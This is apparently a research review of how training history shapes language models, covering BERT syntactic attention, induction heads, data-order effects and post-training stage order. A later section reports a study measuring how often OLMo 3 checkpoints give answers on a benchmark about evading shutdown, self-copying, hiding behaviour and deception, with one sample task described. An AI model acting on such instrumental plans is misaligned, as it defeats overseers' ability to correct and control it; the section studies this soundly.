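Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained 12-layer BERT models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Some heads in such models specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

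To measure it, they take each head's guess at the word most closely related to word i:

guess(i) = the word j with the largest max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention from word i to word j. The method keeps the most accurate head for each type of grammatical relation. The final score is the share of words that these heads link to the correct grammatical parent.

In all three runs, the score jumped during a steep fall in loss at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps, then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply shortly afterwards, so the internal structure came before the grammatical ability. BLiMP tests 67 grammatical patterns, and the model should, for example, prefer "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself".

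A comparison of finished models, however, seemed to suggest that the ability doesn't need the structure. Across 25 BERT runs, models with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. But BERT develops this structure in ordinary training, so comparing ordinary runs cannot show what happens without it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

Loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

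The sum covers all grammatically linked pairs of words. For each pair, γ is the strongest attention that any head gives from i to j plus the strongest that any head gives from j to i. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds. Random guessing scores 50% on BLiMP.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
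|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When Chen and colleagues permanently suppressed the structure, both loss and grammar stayed worse, and neither of the two sudden changes clearly occurred. Promoting the structure didn't help grammar much and made the loss far worse. When they shifted the structure's timing, the rise in grammar still came after it, which is better evidence of causation than the order in ordinary runs.

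The penalty stayed on until the end of training, so the result doesn't show whether the model needs syntactic attention only to learn grammar or every time it uses grammar. Chen and colleagues mention that Ranadive and colleagues did separate these possibilities for class-specific neurons, which networks need only early in training. Grammatically linked words are also often close together, and the suppressed models attended less to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that some closely related property could be responsible for the result.

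### The competing strategy

When syntactic attention was suppressed, the loss had its own sharp early drop, at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues infer that the model was learning a competing strategy that relies on the wider context instead of local grammar. At this point the model began to improve at guessing a missing word from longer stretches of text, and it improved with shorter ones only later. Its attention also depended less on distance. Both observations fit this explanation, but neither identifies a circuit that carries out the strategy.

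The effect depended heavily on when the penalty was released. After 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in normal training, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. Releasing the penalty during the 6,000-step transition produced the worst models. After much longer suppression, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never occurred, as if the competing strategy had replaced it. This resembles Hebbar and Hubinger's idea of an early feature that removes the pressure to learn another. In Singh and colleagues' image-labelling models, by contrast, one strategy helped another to form even though the two competed.

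The benefit of brief suppression had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues report the effects of longer temporary suppression mainly at 100,000 steps, so some of that harm might fade too. The internal representations of the briefly suppressed models became about as similar to those of normal models as two normal runs' are to each other, but their predictions remained further apart than those of two normal runs, a difference that comparing final losses would miss.

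### Later work on induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt suspected that induction heads help function-vector heads to form, so induction heads seemed to be another early mechanism on which later abilities depend. Wang and Murfet showed that researchers can control whether and when induction heads appear. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they gave tokens associated with induction no weight in the loss, and induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Doubling or quadrupling the tokens' weight instead made the heads form sooner.

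*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to later abilities when a model is trained less on copying. The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on 42 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings. For one, they excluded from the loss every token the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair, which was 32% of all tokens. That model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower, in relative terms, than the normal model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever developed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the normal model.

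The loss of copying came from which tokens were excluded, not from the reduced training signal. After 5,000 steps, the model trained without copying targets repeated sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.5% for a model trained with the same number of randomly chosen targets excluded and 93.7% for the normal model.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks in which the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge or from a rule, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The model with little induction averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the model with little induction scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. The ability appeared at a similar time in both models, and function-vector heads still formed and mattered in the model with little induction.

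This kind of in-context learning therefore does not require a sudden, widespread formation of induction heads. Some induction remained, so a weak form of it may still be necessary. In normal models, function-vector heads may also develop from induction heads, even if they can form another way. The main comparison uses one run of each kind, but two further runs and a pair of larger, 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

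Syntactic attention and induction heads both appear abruptly, just before or together with a new ability. Suppressing syntactic attention seriously harmed the associated ability, but suppressing most induction heads did not. Checkpoints from ordinary training runs would not have revealed this difference.

### A removable attention prior

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, studied an aid that they built into the model themselves. Their small transformers have to recall which value went with a given key earlier in the sequence. To help, each head adds a learned bias for relative position to its usual attention score:

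score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + g × bias(i, j)

The first term compares what position i is looking for (q) with what position j offers (k), and d is the length of those vectors. The gate g, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the bias, or "prior". (A second bias, based on the tokens' content, made almost no difference.)

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues held g at 0.5 for 600 steps, lowered it steadily to 0 by step 1,050, and continued training without the prior to step 3,600. They compared this with removing the prior abruptly, removing it after ordinary training, and leaving it in place. The table gives accuracy with the prior off, averaged over five seeds.

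| Training | Accuracy without the prior |
|---|---|
| Gradual fade, steps 600 to 1,050 | 73.4% |
| Sudden switch to 0 at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Sudden switch to 0 at step 600 | 9.7% |
| Full training with the prior, then 2,550 steps without it | 17.8% |
| Prior never faded | 9.5% |
| Prior never present | 9.1% |

The gradual fade, the switch at step 1,050 and the removal after training each included 2,550 steps without the prior, so extra training without it cannot explain the difference in their results. The shape of the fade mattered less than its smoothness. Three smooth schedules gave about 75%, but lowering g in two jumps gave 21%.

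Models that perform similarly with the prior on can differ greatly when it is turned off. In a separate comparison with three seeds, Yang and colleagues lowered g gradually throughout training in one set of models and let the other set learn its own g. The two sets scored 79.2% and 78.0% with the prior on, but 61.7% and 10.0% with it off. Testing the finished models only in their usual state, with the prior on, would have made the two sets look equivalent.

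Yang and colleagues explain the results by treating the best weights as a point that moves as g changes. For a small change in g,

shift in best weights ≈ |change in g| × ‖H⁻¹A‖

H is the curvature of the loss around the current solution, and A describes how the gradient changes with g. During a gradual fade, each shift in the solution is small enough for training to follow. A sudden switch can leave the model too far from the new solution to reach it. A model that has finished training with the prior may get little useful gradient towards a solution without it. The accuracies fit this account but do not test the formula.

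Yang and colleagues examined three runs every 300 steps to see when the replacement mechanism formed. In all three, step 1,200 was the first measurement at which removing a single head lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points, and step 1,500 was the first at which a head put at least a quarter of its attention on the correct value. The heads differed from run to run. They conclude that the circuit consolidates after the prior has gone. The attention result supports this, but the ablation result is less clear because the previous measurement was at step 900, and the heads could have become important before the fade ended at step 1,050.

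It is also unclear what the prior contributes before it fades. Models that kept g at 0.5 throughout scored only 16% with the prior on, although that test may have used a different value of g. So the model may not have had a working recall circuit when the fade began, and the prior may only have prepared the weights for one.

Comparing the endpoints of a successfully faded model would give no sign that it had needed the position bias to form its recall circuit. The untrained network has no such circuit, and the final one has a circuit that works without the bias, which has no effect because g is 0.

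Gradually fading the prior also worked on a second task that required copying from context. It made little difference in linear regression, where models that never had the prior reached a loss of 0.072, compared with 0.065 for models whose prior was faded. An early aid affects the final result much less when a model can learn the solution directly.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that early mechanisms can block later ones or determine whether they form. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in large language models. Yang and colleagues' largest model has about 265,000 parameters and learns artificial tasks. Chen and colleagues studied only one model design, which reads text in both directions. Şahin and colleagues studied the largest models here, in which the supposed dependence on induction heads turned out to be weak.

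The interventions are also far stronger than the differences between ordinary runs. Two runs of the same recipe usually differ in seed and perhaps in some details of the data, whereas Chen and colleagues penalised a whole type of attention and Şahin and colleagues removed a third of the training signal. A large effect from such an intervention shows what a mechanism can do, but not how far ordinary runs will diverge.

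It is also unclear whether these effects survive longer training. The gain from brief suppression in BERT disappeared with more training, but the internal differences in Mutlu's image networks remained. The order of settings used after pretraining can also have some lasting effects on language models. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a model that started DPO with one setting and finished with another was worse at logic than a model that used the final setting throughout, although the first model also trained for twice as many steps. No one has yet followed a brief change to one mechanism through trillions of tokens of training.

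A better test for large models would suppress a mechanism briefly, at several points in training, and then continue normal training to the end with several seeds. It would need matched runs with no intervention, and it should compare the final circuits as well as the loss. When developers publish intermediate weights, the optimiser's state and the order of the data, researchers can run such a test without training every model from the beginning, but changing the earliest mechanisms would still require almost a full run.

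## Lasting effects of the order of data and training stages

The interventions discussed so far penalised a mechanism, removed part of the training signal or built a temporary aid into the model. A milder intervention keeps the same data and objectives and changes only their order. Developers make this change whenever they reshuffle a dataset or decide which post-training stage comes first. Order nearly always makes some difference to the weights, and we can see why by considering just two training steps. Whether the difference survives further training depends on the shape of the loss.

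### Why two steps in opposite orders end apart

Take a model with weights θ and two batches of data, A and B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of their losses at θ, and H_A and H_B the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change as the weights move. A step of size η on A takes the model to θ − ηg_A. At that point B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, so a step on B ends at

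θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

Swapping the letters gives the result of the opposite order:

θ_BA ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The two results differ only in the last term:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that for small steps the error in this approximation is at most proportional to η³. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured the gap in small image networks and found that it was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted size for steps up to 0.01.

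For example, suppose A's loss is x²/2 and B's is (x − 1)²/2, so both have a curvature of 1 and their minima are at 0 and 1. A model starts at x = 0 with η = 0.1. If A comes first, its step does nothing because the model is already at A's minimum, and B's step then moves the model to 0.10. If B comes first, its step moves the model to 0.10, and A's step moves it back to 0.09. The starting gradients are 0 for A and −1 for B, so the formula gives 0.01 × (0 + 1) = 0.01, which equals the difference between the two final positions.

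Both models then continue training on the average of the two losses, which has its minimum at 0.5. Each step moves each model a tenth of its remaining distance to 0.5, so the gap between the models also shrinks by a tenth. About 10% of the gap is left after 22 steps and 0.5% after 50. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, notes that order does not affect the final solution when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. This holds as long as the bowl has a single lowest point.

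The loss of a neural network can preserve the gap between the two models in two ways. First, it may have several minima. If the average loss had a ridge at x = 0.095 with a valley on each side, the two models would move into different valleys and end further apart than they began. Second, it may have flat directions, along which the weights can change without affecting the loss. For example, if the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, every gradient step changes both by the same amount, so the difference between the two weights stays fixed. If that difference isn't the same in both models, the gap remains unless something else, such as weight decay, closes it.

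The formula describes one step on each dataset, whereas real training stages have hundreds or thousands. Sweeney used it to predict which order of two datasets would give a language model the lower loss on a third. With one step per dataset, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time for instruction tuning and 98.9% for DPO, but with 20 steps these figures fell to 73.1% and 72.2%. In a separate set of 1,020 trials with a Llama model, accuracy was 81.5% at 20 steps and 65.3% at 50. Accuracy falls because the gradients and Hessians are taken from the starting point and describe the loss less well as the model moves away from it, so the drop doesn't mean that the order effect itself fades.

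### Momentum and the noise from shuffling

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which each gradient affects only one step. Most developers use optimisers such as AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that with such optimisers the order effect generally grows in proportion to the learning rate η instead of η². Reducing the learning rate tenfold therefore makes the effect ten times smaller instead of a hundred times smaller.

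The simplest case is an optimiser that has only momentum, with a decay rate β. By the end of K steps, the gradient from step r has moved the weights by η times

1 − β^(K−r+1)

times that gradient. With β = 0.9 and two steps, the first gradient has a weight of 0.19 and the second a weight of 0.10, so swapping them changes the result even if the loss has no curvature. Much of this effect is only a delay, however. As training continues and K grows, the weight of every gradient approaches 1.

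The remaining order noise can still mislead someone who compares two finished models. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B for 512 steps on two mixtures of maths and code, with 25 different shuffles of each. A comparison based on one shuffle per mixture had a 16.5% chance of pointing in the opposite direction to the average at the lowest of three learning rates, and a 43.7% chance at the highest. Sweeney's formula implies that a reliable comparison would need about 8 shuffles per mixture at the lowest rate and more than 170 at the highest. The mixtures differed very little in loss, and order noise matters less when the true difference is large.

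### Separating history from recency

Two models that learn A and B in opposite orders usually differ in an uninteresting way. Each is better at what it learned last. Kwapong measured this by dividing each of three image datasets into five two-class tasks and training networks on pairs of tasks in both orders. How much a network forgot about A while learning B was almost the same as the difference in A's loss between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong describes this as close to true by construction. A network that learns A last ends near its best performance on A, so the comparison mostly measures how much learning B second harms performance on A.

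Testing whether training history has a more lasting effect requires giving both models the same final stage of training. Mutlu did this with pairs of image networks that had learned two groups of digits in opposite orders. Sixteen of the 20 pairs came to match in accuracy. Their history scores, which measure internal difference and are 0 for a perfect match, averaged 0.139 and were never below 0.103. Mutlu trained five pairs to 50,000 steps, and the score rose in four of them between step 10,000 and the end. Five pairs are too few to show that the difference keeps growing, but there was no sign that it was shrinking towards zero.

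Mutlu cleared the optimiser's running averages at the start of the shared stage, so momentum from the earlier stages can't explain the difference. In another experiment, the two early stages used the same ten digits, upright in one and rotated 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs in this experiment matched in accuracy, and their average score was 0.162, so the effect doesn't depend on the two stages having different labels.

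The order of training also slightly affected how easy it was to extract information about the digits. When Mutlu trained the new classifiers on 500 examples per digit, their accuracy was almost the same for both orders, but with only 50 examples per digit it differed by 0.6 percentage points.

Flat directions may be part of the cause, since later training can't change the incoming weights of a neuron that is inactive for every image. With the activation function that avoids this problem, the score at 50,000 steps was 0.115 instead of 0.155, and the two networks disagreed on 1.4% of test images instead of 2.6%. The score was lower in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

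These results come from one small network design and one dataset of handwritten digits. Two networks with the same history would have a history score of 0 because their final batches were identical, so a positive score shows that the earlier order left a trace. But it doesn't show whether that trace is larger than one left by ordinary reshuffling.

### Traces of order in language models

Researchers can tell from a language model's internal activity when the model learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets in turn, for five epochs each. The datasets had the same format but covered different famous people. Random strings replaced the people's names so that the model could not use what it knew from pretraining. The researchers then asked the model new questions about these people and averaged its internal activity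 for each of the six groups. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

A probe could distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people the probe had not been trained on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed, so nothing in this training favored keeping the groups distinct. The accuracy of newly trained probes fell to about 63%, where chance is 50%. Most of the drop came in the first few epochs, and accuracy was mostly flat after that. When they mixed the datasets from the beginning, probes scored 50%, so the signal comes from the order of training.

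The direction mainly reflects how recently the model encountered the data. When the researchers repeated one of the six datasets as a seventh stage, its average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Training on a dataset for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its average further in that direction. Differences in loss, confidence or the overall size of the activations did not explain the signal. But the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses this information. It could report which training stage a person appeared in, with about 80% accuracy, only after the researchers had fine-tuned it to do so.

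Order also leaves a trace in the weights, at least briefly. In *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026), pairs of language models took one training step on each of two text sources, in opposite orders. Comparing the difference in their weights with H_B g_A − H_A g_B showed which model had followed which order in 92% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. This trace weakened as training continued. The test requires both models and both sources of data, so it can't recover the history of a single released model. The probe needs only one model, but training the probe requires knowing when that model learned some of the items.

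### When order decides whether a network learns

In the experiments above, order changed how a model ended up but not whether it learned the task. LeDoux describes a case in which order made that difference too. The task was modular addition, as in the grokking experiments, but with a modulus of 9,973. A small transformer trained on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. LeDoux used the same pairs in four different orders:

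| Order of the training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Grouped by the first number's remainder when divided by 99, same order every epoch | 99.5% |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer | The network failed to learn the task |

The two successful networks reached 99.5% after 487 and 659 epochs. LeDoux explains this with the second-order term from the derivation. The contributions from neighbouring batches can add up in a consistent direction if the order stays the same, but they point in different directions and largely cancel if it changes every epoch. Sorting by the answer also produces a consistent signal, but it works against a general solution. The networks were trained with the AdamW optimiser, whose running averages may also have contributed.

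The order also influenced the method that the network learned. Nanda and colleagues found that networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as angles at a few key frequencies. When LeDoux grouped the pairs by remainders of 99, the network's basic frequency was 101 for every seed, close to 9,973 divided by 99. A researcher who compared the untrained and final networks could identify this frequency, but could not explain where it came from using the networks or the individual training examples.

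The result depends on scarce data. With a modulus of 97 and 26.5% of all pairs, a new random order in every epoch also led to a general solution, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster, in a single run of each. The explanation also relies on repeating the same order hundreds of times. Language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so a particular sequence of batches has little chance to build up an effect.

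### Reordering a whole pretraining run

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* tested order under conditions closer to normal pretraining. Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three properties: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. All the orders used the same 2,048-token passages. At a billion parameters, they compared only random order and sorting by verb variety.

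To see whether order changed the course of training, they calculated 14 statistics from the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five phases. The models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders, but spent different amounts of time in each. For instance, they stayed longer in one of the earlier phases when the data was sorted by word frequency. The broad course of training therefore seems much less sensitive to order than LeDoux's result might suggest.

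This evidence is too coarse to show that the models were the same internally. Elgaar and Amiri fitted the phases to summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, and only for runs of the 14-million-parameter model. Two networks could pass through the same five phases and still use different heads for the same job, just as different seeds of Pythia 410M used different heads for verb agreement.

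The order of the training data affected the smaller models late in training. In models with up to 160 million parameters, random order led to a sudden change in which a few directions came to dominate the output weights, and the loss began to rise again. Models trained on sorted text did not show the same sudden change. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on one type of quantifier by about 14. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage. Most of these differences were much smaller at 410 million parameters, and sorting by verb variety no longer improved accuracy on that type of question.

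The study doesn't show that the linguistic properties alone caused these effects. Sorting by word frequency put more computer code near the start and more web text near the end, so the mixture of sources changed during training. The sorted runs also finished on different text from the random runs, with no shared final stage, so some of the differences at the end may be recency effects that a period of ordinary training would remove.

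### Supervised fine-tuning before or after reinforcement learning

The order of post-training stages can make a much larger difference. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied SFT and reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both orders. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0% |
| SFT only | 47.3% |
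| RL only | 49.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5% |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4% |

Adding a penalty for moving away from the earlier output probabilities raised the last figure only to 38.3%.

One explanation is that SFT overwrites what the model learned from RL. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changes the weights in every layer much more than RL does. It adds that the result might be reversed if RL made the larger changes, so the effect may depend more on the size of the updates than on the type of training.

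Overwriting can't easily explain the whole loss. If SFT only erased the effects of RL, the model should end near the 47.3% that SFT achieves alone, provided that both SFT stages were equally long. It ended about ten points lower. Fu and colleagues suggest that RL also makes the model less able to learn from later SFT. After RL, the model's entropy was very low, meaning it gave almost all its probability to a few possible next tokens. When SFT began, entropy rose sharply and accuracy fell, and entropy levelled off after about 90 steps. This timing fits their explanation, but they did not change the entropy alone to test whether the model would then learn normally.

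The two sequences also end with different kinds of training, so recency effects and lasting effects are mixed, as in Kwapong's experiments. The comparison shows that order affects the finished model, but not how much of the difference would remain if both models then went through the same final stage.

### Equal accuracy, different futures

In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two alternative ways, then gave both versions the same final training stage. Both preparations used the same 14-billion-parameter teacher. In SFT, the model learned to reproduce the teacher's correct solutions. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's.

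Preparing the models with SFT or with distillation gave similar accuracy, with SFT slightly ahead on average. Both sets of models then went through the same reinforcement learning on the same problems. After 260 steps, the SFT models scored between 33.4% and 36.8%, and the distilled models between 38.5% and 43.1%. The SFT models improved little after about step 100, while the distilled models were still improving at the end.

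Comparing the models' accuracy or entropy before RL would not have revealed this difference. The two groups overlapped in entropy, and some SFT models started with higher entropy than distilled models but finished lower. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation helps because the model practises on its own answers, as it does in RL, but they did not test this separately. The result is evidence that a model's training history affects what it can learn next, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two groups also differed in the training they received.

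In another of their experiments, distillation removed essentially all the benefit of earlier RL, even though it moved the model's probabilities closer to those of its more accurate teacher. A model that had first gone through RL started distillation at 38.5%, within 3.6 points of its teacher, but fell to 28.4% by the end. A model that went straight into distillation scored 29.2% after 200 steps. By contrast, a brief period of SFT before distillation raised the final score to 35.3%.

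Accuracy before RL was also an unreliable predictor of accuracy after RL in a much larger set of runs. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by RL. In one group of Llama 3 8B models, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Repeating the SFT data for more epochs raised a Qwen3 model's score before RL but lowered it after RL.

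Two other measurements on the same SFT checkpoints predicted the outcome better. One was the loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rose when a model had trained too long on the same data. The other was the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct (pass@k), for a large k. Some of the difference between equally accurate models can therefore be measured before RL begins. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that one study found RL after SFT tends to concentrate probability on answers that were already likely, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint can improve accuracy over many attempts as well as on the first.

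### What later training removes

The lifetime of an order effect depends partly on where it is stored. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* gives a half-life for an optimiser's running averages:

half-life in steps = log 0.5 / log β

AdamW usually keeps a running average of the gradient with β = 0.9 and another of the squared gradient with β = 0.999, which gives half-lives of about 7 and 693 steps. A gradient's contribution to these averages therefore fades quickly compared with the length of a pretraining run, but by then it may have changed the direction in which the weights move. According to the survey, data order has effects on the scale of epochs, and stage boundaries have effects on the scale of many thousands of steps.

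For effects stored in the weights, the experiments with a shared final stage are the most informative:

| Early difference | Shared training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts came first, in Llama 3.2 1B | 30 epochs on all the facts | Probe accuracy of about 63%, down from over 90% |
| Which digits came first, in small image networks | 50,000 steps on all the digits | Almost equal accuracy, but different internal activity |
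| RL or no RL, in Qwen3 4B | Distillation from the same teacher | Almost equal accuracy |
| SFT or distillation, in Qwen3 4B | 260 steps of RL | A gap in accuracy, which had grown |

The first three rows fit the parabola example. Shared training removes a difference that increases the later loss, so a model that has forgotten some of the digits relearns them. The distilled model lost its advantage from RL for the same reason, since the new objective rewarded agreement with the teacher rather than correct answers. A difference in how two equally accurate networks arrange the same information has little or no effect on the loss, so training does little or nothing to remove it.

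The last row shows that a difference can also persist when it affects performance on the training objective. The models prepared with SFT would have earned more reward by answering as well as the distilled ones, but RL learns only from answers that a model already produces, so it has few chances to reinforce a kind of solution that the model rarely writes. This may be why the gap persisted, although Acikgoz and colleagues did not test this explanation. A longer run might still close the gap.

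Effects on accuracy therefore tend to fade when later training covers everything the model learned earlier and gives it a usable signal for relearning what it lost. Effects on the model's internal arrangement and on how well it learns from the next stage can last longer. For language models, the evidence of these longer-lasting effects so far covers 30 epochs on a small dataset or a few hundred steps of RL.

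## What happens between a base model and its instruction-tuned version

The difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version combines the effects of SFT, DPO and often reinforcement learning. A later stage may have reversed an earlier one's effects, or a researcher may credit a lasting change to the wrong stage. Checkpoints released between the stages, mainly from OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, provide examples of both.

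### Instrumental behaviour in OLMo 3

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Reinforcement learning trains a model directly towards an objective, so it might encourage such behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo 3 7B Think at 16 checkpoints: after SFT, after DPO, at 13 points during RLVR, and at the final release.

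The instrumental rate comes from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model must give its plan, including any steps that people might not notice. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour being tested. The rate is the share of the 76 answers that scored at least 0.5, so a single task changes it by 1.3 percentage points.

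The table gives the rate at nine of the checkpoints. The last two columns count the tasks on which the model's answer changed since SFT.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Newly instrumental | No longer instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.00% | 16–36% | – | – |
| DPO | 38.16% | 28–49% | 18 | 8 |
| RL step 175 | 34.21% | 24–45% | 15 | 8 |
| RL step 200 | 46.05% | 34–58% | 22 | 6 |
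| RL step 275 | 38.16% | 28–49% | 17 | 7 |
| RL step 600 | 31.58% | 22–43% | 13 | 8 |
| RL step 800 | 22.37% | 13–32% | 10 | 12 |
| RL step 1,375 | 17.11% | 9–25% | 6 | 12 |
| Final release | 11.84% | 5–20% | 3 | 13 |

Comparing only the SFT model with the final release shows a net fall of 13.2 points. The rate rose by 13.2 points during DPO and then fell by 26.3 during RL, so the comparison misses the rise and shows only half of the fall.

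Even comparing the rate at each checkpoint misses some changes. After DPO, the model's answers had changed on 26 of the 76 tasks, but 18 changed in one direction and 8 in the other, so the rate reflects a net change of only 10.

### How certain the rise and fall are

The best-supported part of the result is the fall during RL, from 29 instrumental answers after DPO to 9 at the end. That difference would be statistically significant whichever tasks were involved. The smaller fall from SFT to the final release is also statistically significant. Alparslan and colleagues compared the two scores for each task and report p-values of 0.009 and 0.02 in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives 0.015 and 0.03 for the same tests.

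The rise is less certain, because a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time if each changed answer were equally likely to go either way. The peak at step 200 is a single checkpoint between two much lower ones, and the highest of 16 noisy measurements tends to be higher than the true maximum. All the other measurements from DPO to step 450 lie between 34% and 41%, so a plateau that begins with DPO fits the data about as well as a peak during RL.

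To test for a change of trend, Alparslan and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the average scores at the 13 RL checkpoints:

average score = β₀ + β₁E + β₂L

E measures training up to step 200 and L measures training after it, both as fractions of 1,375 steps. The reported β₂ is −15.34, significantly below zero, which supports a late decline. However, the break was placed at the peak already observed in the data, which makes a change of slope easier to find. The reported β₀ of 17.29 also doesn't match the published averages, which lie between 25.5 and 42 on a 100-point scale. Fitting the same lines to those averages gives about 36 for β₀, 25 for β₁ and −19 for β₂. In that fit the late decline is still clear, but the early rise within RL is not statistically significant.

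The judge is a more serious source of doubt. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers and counted how often the two judges agreed on whether an answer was instrumental.

| Checkpoint | Agreement between judges | Answers GPT-4o scored below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| RL step 200 | 55.26% | 53.95% |
| Final release | 88.16% | 88.16% |

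They suggest that the final answers are easier to classify consistently. But the two columns are almost identical, as they would be if Gemini had rated nearly every answer as not instrumental. The average difference between the two judges' scores also fits this explanation, since it is close to GPT-4o's average score at all three checkpoints. If Gemini did rate the answers this way, its ratings confirm neither the rise nor the fall, and the pattern depends entirely on what GPT-4o counts as instrumental.

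The prompts were the same at every checkpoint, and their wording explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. The 1,024-token limit on answers could matter more. Think models write out their reasoning first, so the limit may have cut off some answers before the model reached its plan. If the reasoning grew longer during RL, these cutoffs would account for part of the fall.

The larger OLMo 3 32B Think model also had a lower rate at the end of RL (22.37%) than after SFT (35.53%), but Alparslan and colleagues tested it only at those two points. Its rate may have followed the same path as the 7B model's or fallen steadily.

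If the rise is real, it is a transient behaviour. It has not been shown to be a transient mechanism in the sense used here, because nobody has identified or ablated components that produce the instrumental answers at step 200. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that later RL may have made the model less likely to express such plans without changing the representations behind them.

### Ghost heads

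*Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) looks for temporary changes inside OLMo 3 7B. It starts from the observation that, during pretraining, the model becomes able to solve a maths problem at least once in 32 attempts long before it can reliably do so on the first attempt. To find the attention heads involved, the study uses activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the answer.

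Two methods measure that effect. Greedy patching tests only whether the copied output restores the correct answer as the model's top answer. Distributional patching measures how much the probabilities of all the possible answers change. A ghost head has a large effect by the greedy measure and almost none by the distributional one.

A head can look decisive on the greedy measure simply because the model was close to a tie. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31%, and patching one head changes these to 32% and 30%. The head scores highly because the top answer is now correct, but the probabilities have moved by only about 2 percentage points.

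Ghost heads were most common when the training objective changed and became rarer within each phase. During midtraining, patching effects became concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agreed. The study found ghost heads in three model families.

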